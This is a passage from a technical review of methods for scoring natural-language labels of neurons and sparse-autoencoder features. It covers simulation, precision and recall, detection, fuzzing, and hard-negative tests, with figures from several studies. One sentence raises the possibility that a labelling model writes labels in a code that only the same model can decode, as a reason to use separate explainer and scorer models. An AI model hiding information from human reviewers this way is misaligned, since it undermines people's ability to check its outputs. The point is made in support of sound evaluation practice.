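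They also tried the opposite change, removing half of the correct marks at random. The correlation fell for 99% of units with uniform sampling and 88% with top-and-random sampling. Top-and-random sampling is therefore much worse at detecting labels that are too broad than ones that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that including so many strong activations makes the correlation behave more like recall.

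In a second experiment, they used units whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, and checked whether each measure ranked the correct labels above the incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88 with uniform sampling, the highest of any measure they tried, and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling.

Chen points out that top-and-random sampling also lets a scorer do well just by separating the strong excerpts from the random ones, even if it cannot identify which tokens activate the neuron. Chen tested a rule that ignores both the label and the text, predicting 1 for every token in the five strongest excerpts and 0 for every other token. On the 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, this rule averaged 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. GPT-4 was not shown which excerpts were the strongest, so it could not have used the rule,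 but a label that gives only the general topic of the strong excerpts might give a scorer some of the same advantage. Chen recommends also reporting how well the predictions match the activations within each excerpt, which removes this advantage.

### What simulation measures well

An advantage of simulation is that it accounts for how strongly a unit fires. Precision and recall depend only on whether it fires, so a barely positive activation counts as much as the unit's maximum. Suppose the "don't stop" neuron had an activation of 10 in its usual phrases and 0.1 on every other "stop". If any activation above zero counts as firing, the label "the word 'stop'" has perfect precision and recall. On the 15 excerpts in the table, its correlation would be only 0.51, because the simulated activation is the same for every "stop".

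Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own precision and recall figures have this problem, which made features that fire on a large share of tokens look easy to explain. Raising the threshold for firing does not fully solve it. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that reducing activations to "fires" or "silent" loses information, and that no single threshold suits all neurons. In their experiment with known functions, correlation got 0.88, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, got 0.81.

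OpenAI warned in its announcement that even high-scoring labels could do very poorly on texts unlike those in the test, because the labels only describe a correlation and don't explain what produces it. Huang and colleagues consider the errors they found consistent with high simulation scores. A score of 0.8 is good evidence that a label helps to predict a neuron's strongest activations, but not that the neuron fires on everything the label describes and nothing else.

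Some later work nevertheless treats the score as a measure of faithfulness. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, defines a label's faithfulness as the correlation between predicted and real activations on held-out text. How informative this correlation is depends on which texts are held out. A random sample would rarely contain the "stop" counterexamples, even if the explainer had seen none of the texts in it.

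### Simulation for vision neurons

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, adapted simulation to networks that process images. They calibrated SigLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to estimate the probability that an image contains the concept named in a label, and used that probability as the predicted activation. They calculated the correlation between predicted and actual activations over every image in a held-out fifth of their dataset (10,000 images for the standard ImageNet validation set), which avoids top-and-random sampling.

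They tested the whole range of activations because a neuron's strongest activations account for little of its effect. In the image classifier ResNet-50, they set each neuron's activation to zero and measured how the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each image. The 100 images that activated a neuron most strongly, 0.2% of the total, accounted for an average of only 1.5% of its effect, while the top half of the images accounted for 77%. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. A label that mentions only skiing would do well on the strongest images, and only the weaker activations would reveal that it omits the dogs.

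Oikarinen and Weng label such neurons with weighted sums of concepts. One label begins with 2.78 times "snowmobile" plus 2.60 times "ski". To predict an activation, they multiply each weight by SigLIP's probability for that concept and add the results. This kind of label can accurately describe several concepts and how strongly the neuron responds to each.

They also argue that the explainer and the scorer should be different models. If one model does both jobs, it may make the same mistake about a concept both times, so a label that would mislead a person still scores well. The explainer might even write in a code that only the same model can interpret. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 for both jobs, but checked that people also preferred the higher-scoring labels.

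*LINE* (2026) still uses the SigLIP test to evaluate labels for vision neurons. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) adapts simulation to models that take both images and text. It scores visual neurons only on the image part of the input and text neurons only on the text part. For neurons that respond to both, it calculates one correlation for images and one for text, then averages them.

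Researchers who study language models could also test each label on thousands of random excerpts, but Gao and colleagues say that measuring precision is extremely expensive when GPT-4 is the scorer. Using random excerpts would also be wasteful for units that rarely fire. A neuron that fires on 0.005% of excerpts would fire on average once in 20,000, so almost all the excerpts scored would be ones where it doesn't fire.

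## Measuring precision and recall on new inputs

Random excerpts are an inefficient way to find a label's mistakes, because few contain anything that the label describes or that makes the unit fire. Huang and colleagues instead tested whether a label was too broad by having a language model write sentences that, according to the label, should activate the neuron. They tested whether it was too narrow by searching a corpus for text that did activate the neuron and checking whether the label covered it.

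### Two sets of test sentences

A label describes an infinite set of strings, so Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to list 20 of them. For "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", its list included "grateful", "vital", "neglect" and "forgive". GPT-3.5 then wrote a sentence around each word, such as "Time management is key to achieving success in any endeavor." The researchers ran the sentences through GPT-2 XL and recorded whether the neuron fired on the listed word. If a word or phrase had several tokens, they used the highest activation on any of those tokens.

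For the other set, they searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fires and kept the sentence around each one. They then used GPT-3.5 to identify which strings the label covered. In a sample prompt for the label "color-related words", GPT-3.5 picked out "green", "brown", "silver", "white" and "blue" from a list of 20. The other 15 included "north", "narrow", "grandchildren" and "hawaii".

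Huang and colleagues checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid. Most of the mistakes involved labels about spelling, because GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters inside a token. A simple program could check those labels instead. The researchers removed the incorrect and ambiguous sentences before calculating scores.

### The formulas

Let S be the test strings that the label covers and A the test strings on which the neuron's activation is above zero. S ∩ A is the set of strings that belong to both, and vertical bars stand for the number of strings in a set. Then

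precision = |S ∩ A| / |S|

recall = |S ∩ A| / |A|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A label with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of only 0.18, although their ordinary average is 0.55.

Suppose the neuron fires in 12 of the 20 sentences written from a label, and the corpus search adds 12 sentences in which the neuron fires on something the label leaves out. Precision is 12/20, or 0.6. Recall is 12/24, or 0.5, and F1 is 0.55. If the search had added 24 such sentences, recall would have been 12/36, or 0.33, for the same neuron and label. Recall therefore depends on how many sentences of each kind the researchers include, so it does not estimate how much of the neuron's activity in ordinary text the label covers. Precision also depends on the test's design, because every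 listed word counts equally, however rare it is in real text.

### Results for 300 high-scoring labels

Huang and colleagues drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8, which were among the best labels in OpenAI's release. The labels had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. On average, the neurons were silent on more than a third of the examples that their labels describe. When the researchers paired labels with random neurons, the average F1 was 0.00, so the real labels contain information about their neurons. Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

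Across the 300 labels, the correlation between F1 and simulation score was −0.1. If the two scores were unrelated, a sample of this size would still give a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in twelve. All the simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range can hide a relationship that would be obvious across all neurons, so a label that scores 0.9 may well be better than one that scores 0.2. The result suggests only that once a label has passed 0.8, a higher simulation score is no reason to trust it more, which fits the earlier finding that ten excerpts rarely include a counterexample.

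### What the errors look like

The table gives examples for three of the neurons.

| Label | Fires, as the label predicts | Silent, although the label covers it | Fires, although the label does not cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "color-related words" | A sentence about a sky in violet and pink | A sentence about a garden in magenta | A sentence about a woman opening a bakery |
| "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities" | "themselves", in a sentence about taking the blame | "herself", in a sentence about getting ready for an interview | A sentence about twisting a doorknob |
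| "the word 'most' and words related to comparison" | "most people", in a sentence about a lottery | "most talented", in a sentence about an artist | A sentence about people's open hostility |

The third neuron was silent on "most talented", which is the kind of comparison its label singles out.

Some errors follow a pattern that a better label could include. Huang and colleagues describe a neuron labelled "days of the week" that also fires on "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow "on". In their examples of days where it doesn't fire, the day doesn't follow "on". The preposition seems to matter as much as the day. But if this is the neuron mentioned earlier that didn't fire on "Thursday", "on" isn't strictly required, because that neuron fired on "every Wednesday evening".

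Another neuron had the label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy" and the same sentence with "drastic". The neuron's activations had similar distributions for large and small changes, so a label about the size of a change would fit it better. When they read 100 labels with recall errors, they found at least six that involved opposites like these.

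In most recall errors, the neuron fired on text that was unrelated to its label but formed a coherent concept of its own, as one would expect of a polysemantic neuron. Those labels would need a second description alongside the first, because rewording the first would not fix them.

### Reading several neurons together

A single neuron might look unreliable because the model spreads a concept over several neurons, each of which responds to part of it. To test this, Huang and colleagues took groups of neurons with similar labels and trained a linear probe on each group. The probe takes a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, adds a constant, and counts the group as firing if the total is above zero. They compared these groups with groups of randomly chosen neurons.

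| Neurons read | F1, neurons chosen by label | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1, without a probe | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 1, with a probe | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Larger groups predicted the label's concept better, but groups of random neurons improved much faster with size. At 16 neurons, groups chosen by label had an F1 only 0.04 higher than random groups. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that the smaller groups already included most of the relevant neurons. The random groups' scores also suggest that information about these concepts is spread across many neurons, so a probe can recover much of it from almost any 16. A high F1 for a large group is therefore little evidence that the individual labels are right.

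### Generation scoring

EleutherAI uses only the precision half of this test and calls it generation scoring. A language model reads a label and writes ten examples that should activate the feature. The score is the number of examples that actually activate it.

In July 2024, EleutherAI applied it to 300 labels for features of a GPT-2 SAE with about 131,000 features, and reported that the model's examples failed to activate the feature for a "significant fraction" of the labels. It suggested that the model may have been bad at writing examples, or that the label may have left out context that the feature depends on. The label "the word 'stop'" for the "don't stop" feature would fail for the second reason, since a model could easily write ten sentences about bus stops and stop signs, which wouldn't activate the feature.

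Generation scoring cannot detect a label that is too narrow. Given the label "'stop' after 'don't'", a model would write ten sentences containing "don't stop", and the label would get a perfect score even though the feature also fires on "stop" after "won't".

A broad label may also pass by luck. EleutherAI points out that a model asked for examples of "stop" might keep writing the common phrase "don't stop". Those examples would activate the feature and hide the error. The score covers only the examples the model writes, and ten is a small sample.

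### Weak points of the test

Huang and colleagues' list of 20 strings has a similar limitation. A language model asked for colours will probably begin with the common ones, and a neuron may treat rare ones differently. The corpus search can only find inputs that are in its corpus, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed how much a corpus can miss. They took features of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as never firing and fed the model new prompts, some written by a language model and some made of random combinations of likely tokens. At least one of these prompts activated each of 62% of the features from SAEs trained on the activations passed between layers, and 9% of those from SAEs trained on the output of one kind of layer.

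In both halves of the test, a language model also has to interpret the label, and it is least reliable in borderline cases. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) had several models rate how clearly a text expresses a label and compared their ratings with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o mini agreed on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o considered unrelated to the label and 79% of those that clearly expressed it, but on only 45% of those that partly expressed it. Huang and colleagues' manual check guards against such mistakes, but it would be impractical for millions of features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a less laborious precaution for tests on natural text. Two models from different companies each write labels and test the other's on articles that weren't used to write them.

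If a label is a pattern of tokens instead of an English phrase, a program can find every match, so no judge is needed. Gao and colleagues built such patterns for SAE features by cutting activating texts down to the shortest ending that still activated the feature, then putting a wildcard in place of any token that didn't matter. Measuring precision then took little compute, but the patterns can express only simple rules. One of their published examples has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

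A threshold of zero counts weak activations the same as strong ones, which probably makes some labels look worse than they are. Huang and colleagues report results only for this threshold, so it is hard to know how many of the recall errors would remain if weak activations did not count. Zero is a more natural threshold for SAE features than for neurons, because SAE features have an activation of exactly zero on most tokens.

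The test's short, isolated sentences are also not typical of the text from which GPT-4 wrote the labels. A neuron might fire reliably on "Thursday" in event listings but never in a sentence about grocery shopping. The label "days of the week" would still be wrong as written, because it omits this condition. But for someone using it only on event listings, the label would be more accurate than the test suggests.

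The audit covers labels that GPT-4 wrote in 2023 for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. Huang and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to newer architectures. Explainers have improved since then, and most researchers now label SAE features instead of neurons.

### Measurements on SAE features

The closest later measurements use different formulas, so their results can't be compared directly with an F1 of 0.56. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write five sentences that should activate a feature and five that should not. A label passed if the average activation was higher for the first five. For SAEs trained on the activations passed between the layers of Gemma 2 2B, labels written from the examples that activated a feature most strongly passed about 57% of the time. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the figure was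 86%.

Neurons' higher pass rate doesn't mean that they have better labels. A neuron's activation nearly always differs between two texts, so a meaningless label should pass about half the time. An SAE feature is inactive on most text, so a meaningless label will often give two averages of zero, and a tie counts as a failure. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that a pass-or-fail test may oversimplify how features behave. They also suspect that it favours long labels, which give the model more chances to include at least one activating token.

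Puri and colleagues object to Huang and colleagues' reliance on a single threshold. They also argue that tests with 5 to 20 generated sentences are small, and that tests focused on particular words are unsuited to abstract concepts. Their own framework replaces precision with *clarity*. A language model writes texts from the label, and the researchers compare each one with texts drawn at random from a corpus. If p is the share of pairs in which the written text activates the feature more strongly,

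clarity = |2p − 1|

A clarity of 1 means that the feature's activations perfectly separate texts written to fit the label from random texts, and 0 means that they don't separate them at all. For a single feature, a clarity of 0.43 means that a text written to fit the label activates the feature more strongly than a random text about 72% of the time.

A second measure, *purity*, is closer to recall. A language model rates natural texts for whether they express the label, and the researchers discard the borderline ones. For every possible activation threshold, they calculate the share of texts above it that express the label, then take a weighted average of these shares. Purity is therefore low if unrelated texts activate the feature as strongly as related ones.

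The table gives averages for random samples of 1,000 features or neurons from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Labels | Clarity | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Neuronpedia, SAE with 65,000 features | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Puri and colleagues, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Puri and colleagues, SAE with 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Puri and colleagues, neurons | 0.67 | 0.61 |

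Puri and colleagues' labels did better than Neuronpedia's, but the team had an advantage because it had used the framework to refine its prompts. Both sets of labels did worse on the larger SAE. The researchers suggest this is because its features represent finer distinctions, which are harder to put into words.

SAE features had higher purity than neurons but lower clarity. Puri and colleagues attribute this to labels that are nearly right but leave out context. For example, one feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt" but is labeled "belt". A model that rates natural texts containing the expression will mark them as mentioning a belt, so purity is high. A model asked to write about belts will produce text about leather and buckles, which doesn't activate the feature, so clarity is low. Writing new text therefore reveals an error that rating text that already activates the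 feature would miss.

Even a perfect label could fail such a test if the feature itself is unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this separately by leaving the label out of the test. They showed 15 short texts that activate a feature to GPT-4.1 mini and asked it for ten more like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. When they added automatically written labels to the prompt in early trials, the new texts became less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues believe this happened because some of the labels were too general.

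In a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. People compared the texts that failed to activate a feature with the originals, without knowing where the texts came from. They rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from texts that activate the feature, and gave the same rating to 83% of texts that did activate it. Even an accurate description of the texts that activate a low-sensitivity feature would have low precision, because the feature misses many texts of that kind.

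Average sensitivity was high, but it fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. These averages leave out 51% of features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger, because Tian and colleagues excluded any feature that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples or that often stopped firing when they cut its examples to about 20 tokens. Features that need long context would also be likely to fail any test made of isolated sentences, regardless of their labels.

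## Detection, fuzzing and the choice of non-activating texts

Paulo and colleagues test labels on corpus excerpts whose activations they have already recorded, so they don't have to run newly written sentences through the subject model to find out whether a feature fires. Their scorer uses the label as a classifier, giving one yes-or-no answer per excerpt about whether the feature fires. This is easier than simulation, where the scorer predicts a number for every token.

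Their reason is that SAE features rarely fire. If a feature is zero on almost all text, most of the variation in its activation comes from the difference between zero and anything above zero. Predicting only two values, zero and the feature's average activation when it fires, could therefore capture most of that variation.

Yes-or-no answers lose the information about activation strength that simulation keeps. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) isolates this loss with 80 synthetic features, each of which activates strongly in one kind of scene, moderately in a second and not at all in a third. Each feature has two labels of similar length. One ranks the three scenes correctly, and the other swaps the strong and moderate scenes. Both labels imply the same yes-or-no answers for all three scenes, so a score based on these answers gives no reason to prefer the correct label.

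### Which excerpts, and which tokens

In *detection*, the scorer receives the label and five excerpts in random order. It returns a 1 for each excerpt on which it predicts the feature will fire and a 0 otherwise. For its 2024 tests, EleutherAI used 50 activating excerpts per feature, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 non-activating excerpts drawn at random. Because the two groups differed in size, it reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the scorer's accuracy on each group.

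In *fuzzing*, each excerpt has marks around some of its tokens, and the scorer judges whether every marked token fits the label. In one worked example in the prompt, the label is about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". Marks around "tight end" are correct, while marks around "about" and "men" in a sentence about coaches are wrong.

The detection prompt uses the same label, and its answer key is debatable. It marks an excerpt that mentions a tackle and a guard as activating but one about a defensive end as non-activating, although all three are football positions. Such examples may not teach a scorer how literally to read a label.

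Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score, because each can miss a fault that another reveals. For example, one feature of Gemma 2 9B fires on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". Its label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. In fuzzing, the scorer correctly accepted the marks around "is". But linking verbs occur in most sentences, so the label was little help in detecting which excerpts activate the feature. A high fuzzing score with a low detection score is a sign that a label describes the right tokens but leaves out their context.

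Another feature's label, which describes web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. For fuzzing, the scorer only had to tell marked links from marked text that was not a link. For simulation, it had to predict which parts of an address activate the feature, and the label does not include that information.

The rank correlation between two scores measures how similarly they order the labels. Across 800 labels, it was 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation and 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. This pattern makes sense because fuzzing and simulation both depend on which tokens activate the feature, while detection depends on which excerpts do.

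### Surprisal and embedding scores

Paulo and colleagues also tried two scores for which no model has to answer a question. *Surprisal scoring* uses the probability that a language model assigns to an excerpt after reading the label. For an excerpt x and a label z, the information value of the label is

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

where z₀ is a filler label, "Various unrelated sentences". A good label should make activating excerpts easier to predict and do less for silent ones. The score is the chance that a random activating excerpt has a higher information value than a random silent one, so 0.5 is what a useless label would get.

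*Embedding scoring* measures similarity instead of information value. A model with 400 million parameters turns the label and each excerpt into lists of numbers, and the researchers calculate how closely the label's list matches each excerpt's. A model with 7 billion parameters did not do significantly better.

Embedding similarity works for topics but does poorly on function words. One feature fires on "plus" in sentences about construction costs, potato bread and comic books, and its label is about conjunctions and logical operators. The label scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, because the sentences have little else in common with the label. Another label, about verbs and prepositions of movement, scored 0.74 on embedding because most of the activating excerpts mentioned movement, but 0.04 on simulation because the scorer picked the wrong words.

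### Cost and agreement with people

The table compares the scores for 100 excerpts per feature. The prices are for Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, except for embedding. Simulation has two figures, one for predicting all of an excerpt's activations in one pass and one for predicting them token by token.

| Score | Input tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
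|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 104,900 or 496,900 | $3,600 or $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | – | – | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 4,000 | $50 | 0.32 |

The practical gap in cost is wider than the table suggests. Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar fuzzing and detection scores, but Claude gave higher simulation scores, so Paulo and colleagues think it fairer to compare fuzzing by Llama with simulation by Claude. Simulation with Claude would cost about $219,000 per 100,000 features if done token by token, which is the only option when a closed model's probabilities are unavailable. This is more than 300 times the price of fuzzing with Llama.

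For the last column, people rated how well 81 labels matched a total of 700 excerpts. They chose from four options, ranging from "Explanation not related to the text" to "Explanation describes the activation of the tokens". Paulo and colleagues averaged each label's ratings over at least five excerpts, then compared the averages with the automatic scores.

With only 81 labels, each of the top three correlations has a margin of error of more than 0.1, so fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection could be due to chance. There is also reason to expect fuzzing to lead, because a rater who decides whether a label describes the active tokens in an excerpt is doing almost the same task as a fuzzing scorer.

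Agreement with the raters is also limited as evidence, because the rating options only make sense for excerpts on which the feature fires. A rater who sees "don't stop" with an activation on "stop" will give full marks to the label "the word 'stop'", and will do so again for every similar excerpt. The rater would not see that the feature does not fire on mentions of bus stops. Agreement with such ratings therefore partly measures how plausible a label is.

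Raters can still notice poor recall if the excerpts include some of the less common things that activate the feature, because a label that is too narrow will get low marks on those excerpts. They have almost no way to notice poor precision.

### Wrong marks that the scorer accepted

Fuzzing is meant to add a check that human raters lack, because some of the marks are wrong and the scorer should reject them. EleutherAI made its wrong examples from activating excerpts. It took seven excerpts from each tenth of a feature's activation range. In five, it marked the tokens that activated the feature, and in the other two it marked randomly chosen tokens that did not. The number of wrong marks matched the average number of correct ones, so the scorer could not tell the examples apart by counting marks.

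On reading the results, EleutherAI found that fuzzing "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples". It suspected that the task was too hard for the scorer, Llama 3 70B, and found this worrying because random tokens should be easy to reject. A scorer that accepted every excerpt without using the label would be right on 50 of the 70, giving an accuracy of 71% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

Paulo and colleagues' later results look better. A scorer with their median fuzzing accuracy of 0.76, on an even split of activating and non-activating examples, must reject at least 52% of the wrong examples, even if it accepts every right one. But the wrong examples may also have become easier to reject. In their account of the web-address feature, the scorer could reject marked text simply because it was not a link. Wrong examples no longer had to be excerpts that fit the label but had the wrong tokens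 marked.

### A feature that fires on one text in 10,000

A high detection score can also be misleading, because half of the test texts activate the feature but almost no natural texts do. Suppose a feature fires on one text in 10,000, and a scorer using its label picks out 90% of the texts on which it fires and, wrongly, 1% of the rest.

| | Half-and-half test | One million natural texts |
|---|---|---|
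| Texts on which the feature fires | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, texts the label picks out | 90 | 90 |
| Texts on which the feature is silent | 100 | 999,900 |
| Of these, texts the label picks out | 1 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 90/91 = 98.9% | 90/10,089 = 0.9% |

In general, if π is the share of texts on which the feature fires, r the label's recall and q the share of silent texts it wrongly picks out, then

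precision = rπ / (rπ + q(1 − π))

When π is tiny, precision depends almost entirely on whether q is tiny too. To reach a precision of 50% in this example, q would have to be about 0.009%, or one silent text in 11,000. A test with 100 silent texts cannot measure an error rate that low. Even if q is 1%, the test has a 37% chance of finding no mistakes, and finding none is compatible with a q of up to about 3%. To be reasonably sure that q is below 0.009%, researchers would need around 33,000 silent texts with no mistakes.

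The half-and-half test can also rank two labels in the wrong order. Suppose a second, narrower label for the same feature has a recall of only 60% but wrongly picks out just 0.01% of silent texts. Its accuracy on the half-and-half test is about 80%, well below the first label's 94.5%, but its precision on natural text is 37.5%, about 40 times that of the first label.

How much this matters depends on how the label is used. Someone who sees the feature fire and wants to know what the text is likely to contain needs the label's recall, which is 90% at any base rate. But for the earlier alarm built on an "insults" feature, the label's precision is the share of insults that the alarm catches. At a precision of 0.9%, the alarm would miss about 99 of every 100 insults.

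These mistakes may also come from the scorer rather than the label. Even with a perfect label, a scorer will misjudge some of a million texts, and at a base rate of one in 10,000, an error rate of 1% is enough to cause the whole drop in precision. Low precision at the natural rate therefore does not prove that the label is bad. This problem does not arise for labels that a program can check, such as "the word 'stop'".

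### Why random silent texts are too easy

More random texts would measure q more accurately, but most would be wasted. Paulo and colleagues report that most features are active in less than 0.1% of their data, which makes the remaining texts extremely varied. If a feature fires on one sense of a word, a random non-activating text probably won't contain the word or discuss its subject. The scorer can then reject the text with only a rough idea of the topic, even if the label is imprecise.

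As with simulation, random excerpts would rarely show that the label "the word 'stop'" is too broad for the "don't stop" neuron. If 0.1% of excerpts contain "stop" in a phrase that leaves the neuron silent, a set of 100 random silent excerpts has a less than 10% chance of including one. A single such excerpt would lower the label's accuracy by only half a percentage point on a test with 200 excerpts.

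EleutherAI's form of fuzzing does not help either. It places both the right and the wrong marks in excerpts that activate the neuron, where "stop" nearly always follows "don't" or "can't". The scorer accepts a marked "stop" and rejects a marked "the", so the label passes. EleutherAI concluded that detection and fuzzing share simulation's bias towards recall.

Lamsiyah and colleagues count a label as only moderately supported if it predicts activation on unseen positive and negative examples but has not passed tests on hard negatives. Researchers have looked for hard negatives among texts that activate neighbouring features and among non-activating texts with a similar meaning, and have also made them by editing texts.

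### Texts that activate neighbouring features

Because of feature splitting, a feature's nearest neighbours in the dictionary are a natural source of texts that are hard to classify. EleutherAI found these neighbours using the cosine similarity between the features' directions, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. Texts that activate a close neighbour then serve as possible counterexamples to the label.

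A label passes if the scorer can use it to tell the feature's own texts from those of the neighbouring feature. According to Paulo and colleagues, two research efforts in 2024 found that a significant fraction of existing labels fail to separate very similar features. Such a label may be true of its own feature's texts but equally true of the neighbour's.

Neighbouring features often activate on the same texts, so a text that activates a neighbour may also activate the feature under test, in which case it is not a negative example. EleutherAI acknowledged that its method did not fully deal with this and put the results in an appendix. Keeping only the texts that do not activate the feature under test would solve that part of the problem.

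Absorption makes some of the remaining texts hard to interpret. They contain the concept that the broader feature's label describes, but the SAE represents it there with a narrower feature, so the broader one does not activate. These texts count against the label, even though a better description of the concept would not fix the mismatch.

The method can also miss texts that almost activate a feature, because those texts may not activate any of its neighbours. A feature's direction determines what it adds to the model's activations, which need not match what makes it fire, so two features with similar directions might respond to quite different texts.

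### Similar sentences on which the feature is silent

A more direct approach is to search for sentences that resemble the activating ones but cause no activation. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) select such sentences by similarity, call them close negative sentences, and use them to test labels. For the "don't stop" neuron, close negatives might include "The bus didn't stop" or "Tell them to stop".

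They report that close negatives are better at showing that a label is false, and that testing with them exposes biases in existing labelling methods. In their view, existing labels tend to be too broad and to miss polysemanticity. This agrees with what Huang and colleagues found for neurons by a different route. A ranking of labelling methods by ordinary detection scores may also change on harder texts, because a method that writes broad labels loses little when the non-activating texts are random.

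Precision on a set of hard negatives can be higher or lower than precision on natural text. Suppose again that a feature fires on one text in 10,000 and that its label has a recall of 90%. Another five texts in 10,000 are similar but don't activate the feature, and the label wrongly picks out 40% of them and no other non-activating texts. A test with 100 activating texts and 100 random non-activating ones will almost certainly give a precision of 100%. With 100 hard negatives in place of the random texts, precision is 90/130, or 69%. In 10,000 natural texts, the label picks out an average of 0.9 texts correctly and two wrongly, so its precision on natural text is 31%. Researchers can calculate this last figure only if they also estimate how common the similar texts are, which they can't do from the test set alone.

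When a feature does not activate on a text that looks just like its activating ones, the feature may also be at fault. Tian and colleagues found features that did not activate on many texts that people could not tell apart from activating ones. The more closely the non-activating texts resemble the activating ones, the more of them will be cases like this, which no reasonable label could exclude.

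Real examples that differ in only the relevant respect may also be scarce. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) studied this with images in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*. In their version of detection, GPT-4.1 reads a label and predicts which images activate the feature. They varied the non-activating images that the explainer saw while writing the label. Some were random. For others, they adjusted an activating image's internal representation to remove the concept, then retrieved the real images closest to the result. A third kind came from an image generator, which produced pairs meant to differ only in the concept.

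The table gives the average F1 of the resulting labels, for which GPT-4.1 was also the explainer. The nearest real images have two scores because the researchers measured closeness in two ways.

| Silent images shown to the explainer | Synthetic faces | Tissue slides | Remote sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 0.678 | 0.673 |
| Random | 0.659 | 0.684 | 0.696 |
| Nearest real images | 0.586, 0.597 | 0.641, 0.634 | 0.617, 0.618 |
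| Generated pairs | 0.672 | 0.605 | 0.652 |

Giving the explainer the nearest real non-activating images led to worse labels than giving it no non-activating images. Meissen and colleagues take this to mean that real images rarely differ only in the relevant concept. The generated pairs helped only with faces, where a generator can add or remove glasses or a hat. For satellite-type images, it is unclear what the opposite of "open water" would be. With another explainer, Qwen3-VL, random images beat the generated pairs on faces too.

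On an evenly split test, a label that fits every image has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.667, about the same as the best result for faces. The labels behind that result were still informative, since their average precision was 0.73. But broad labels score so well on F1 with an even split that it is a poor way to test whether hard negatives have made a label more exact. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how hard it is to find good negatives than about how useful they are in a test.

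### Edited texts

If a corpus lacks the right counterexample, researchers can make one by editing an activating text. Changing one thing at a time also identifies the condition that matters, which a text that is only similar often cannot do. For example, if "don't stop" activates a neuron and "please stop" does not, the explanation must account for the first word.

In 2024, EleutherAI proposed two ways to edit activating texts. The first replaces the activating token with a synonym that doesn't activate the feature, to test whether a label about a group of words is precise enough. The second has a language model rewrite the context but keep the token, to test whether the label includes too much or too little about the context. EleutherAI was less hopeful about simply asking a model for counterexamples, because models at the time were poor at writing texts that almost contained a concept.

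The right edit depends on the label. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature for a grammatical contrast should still activate when the vocabulary changes, while a feature for a particular word need not. If a feature no longer activates after "stop" is replaced with "cease", that is evidence against the label "requests to end something" but not against the label "the word 'stop'".

In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) use edits to test an especially ambitious kind of label, that of a "reasoning feature". Researchers sometimes look for these features by choosing those that fire more on reasoning than on other text. But reasoning text also tends to contain certain words and phrases, and a feature that fires on those would pass the same selection. The team's simplified theoretical analysis gives a reason to expect this,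 because the pressure to keep few features active favours stable, simple patterns that accompany a behaviour over the varied content of the behaviour itself.

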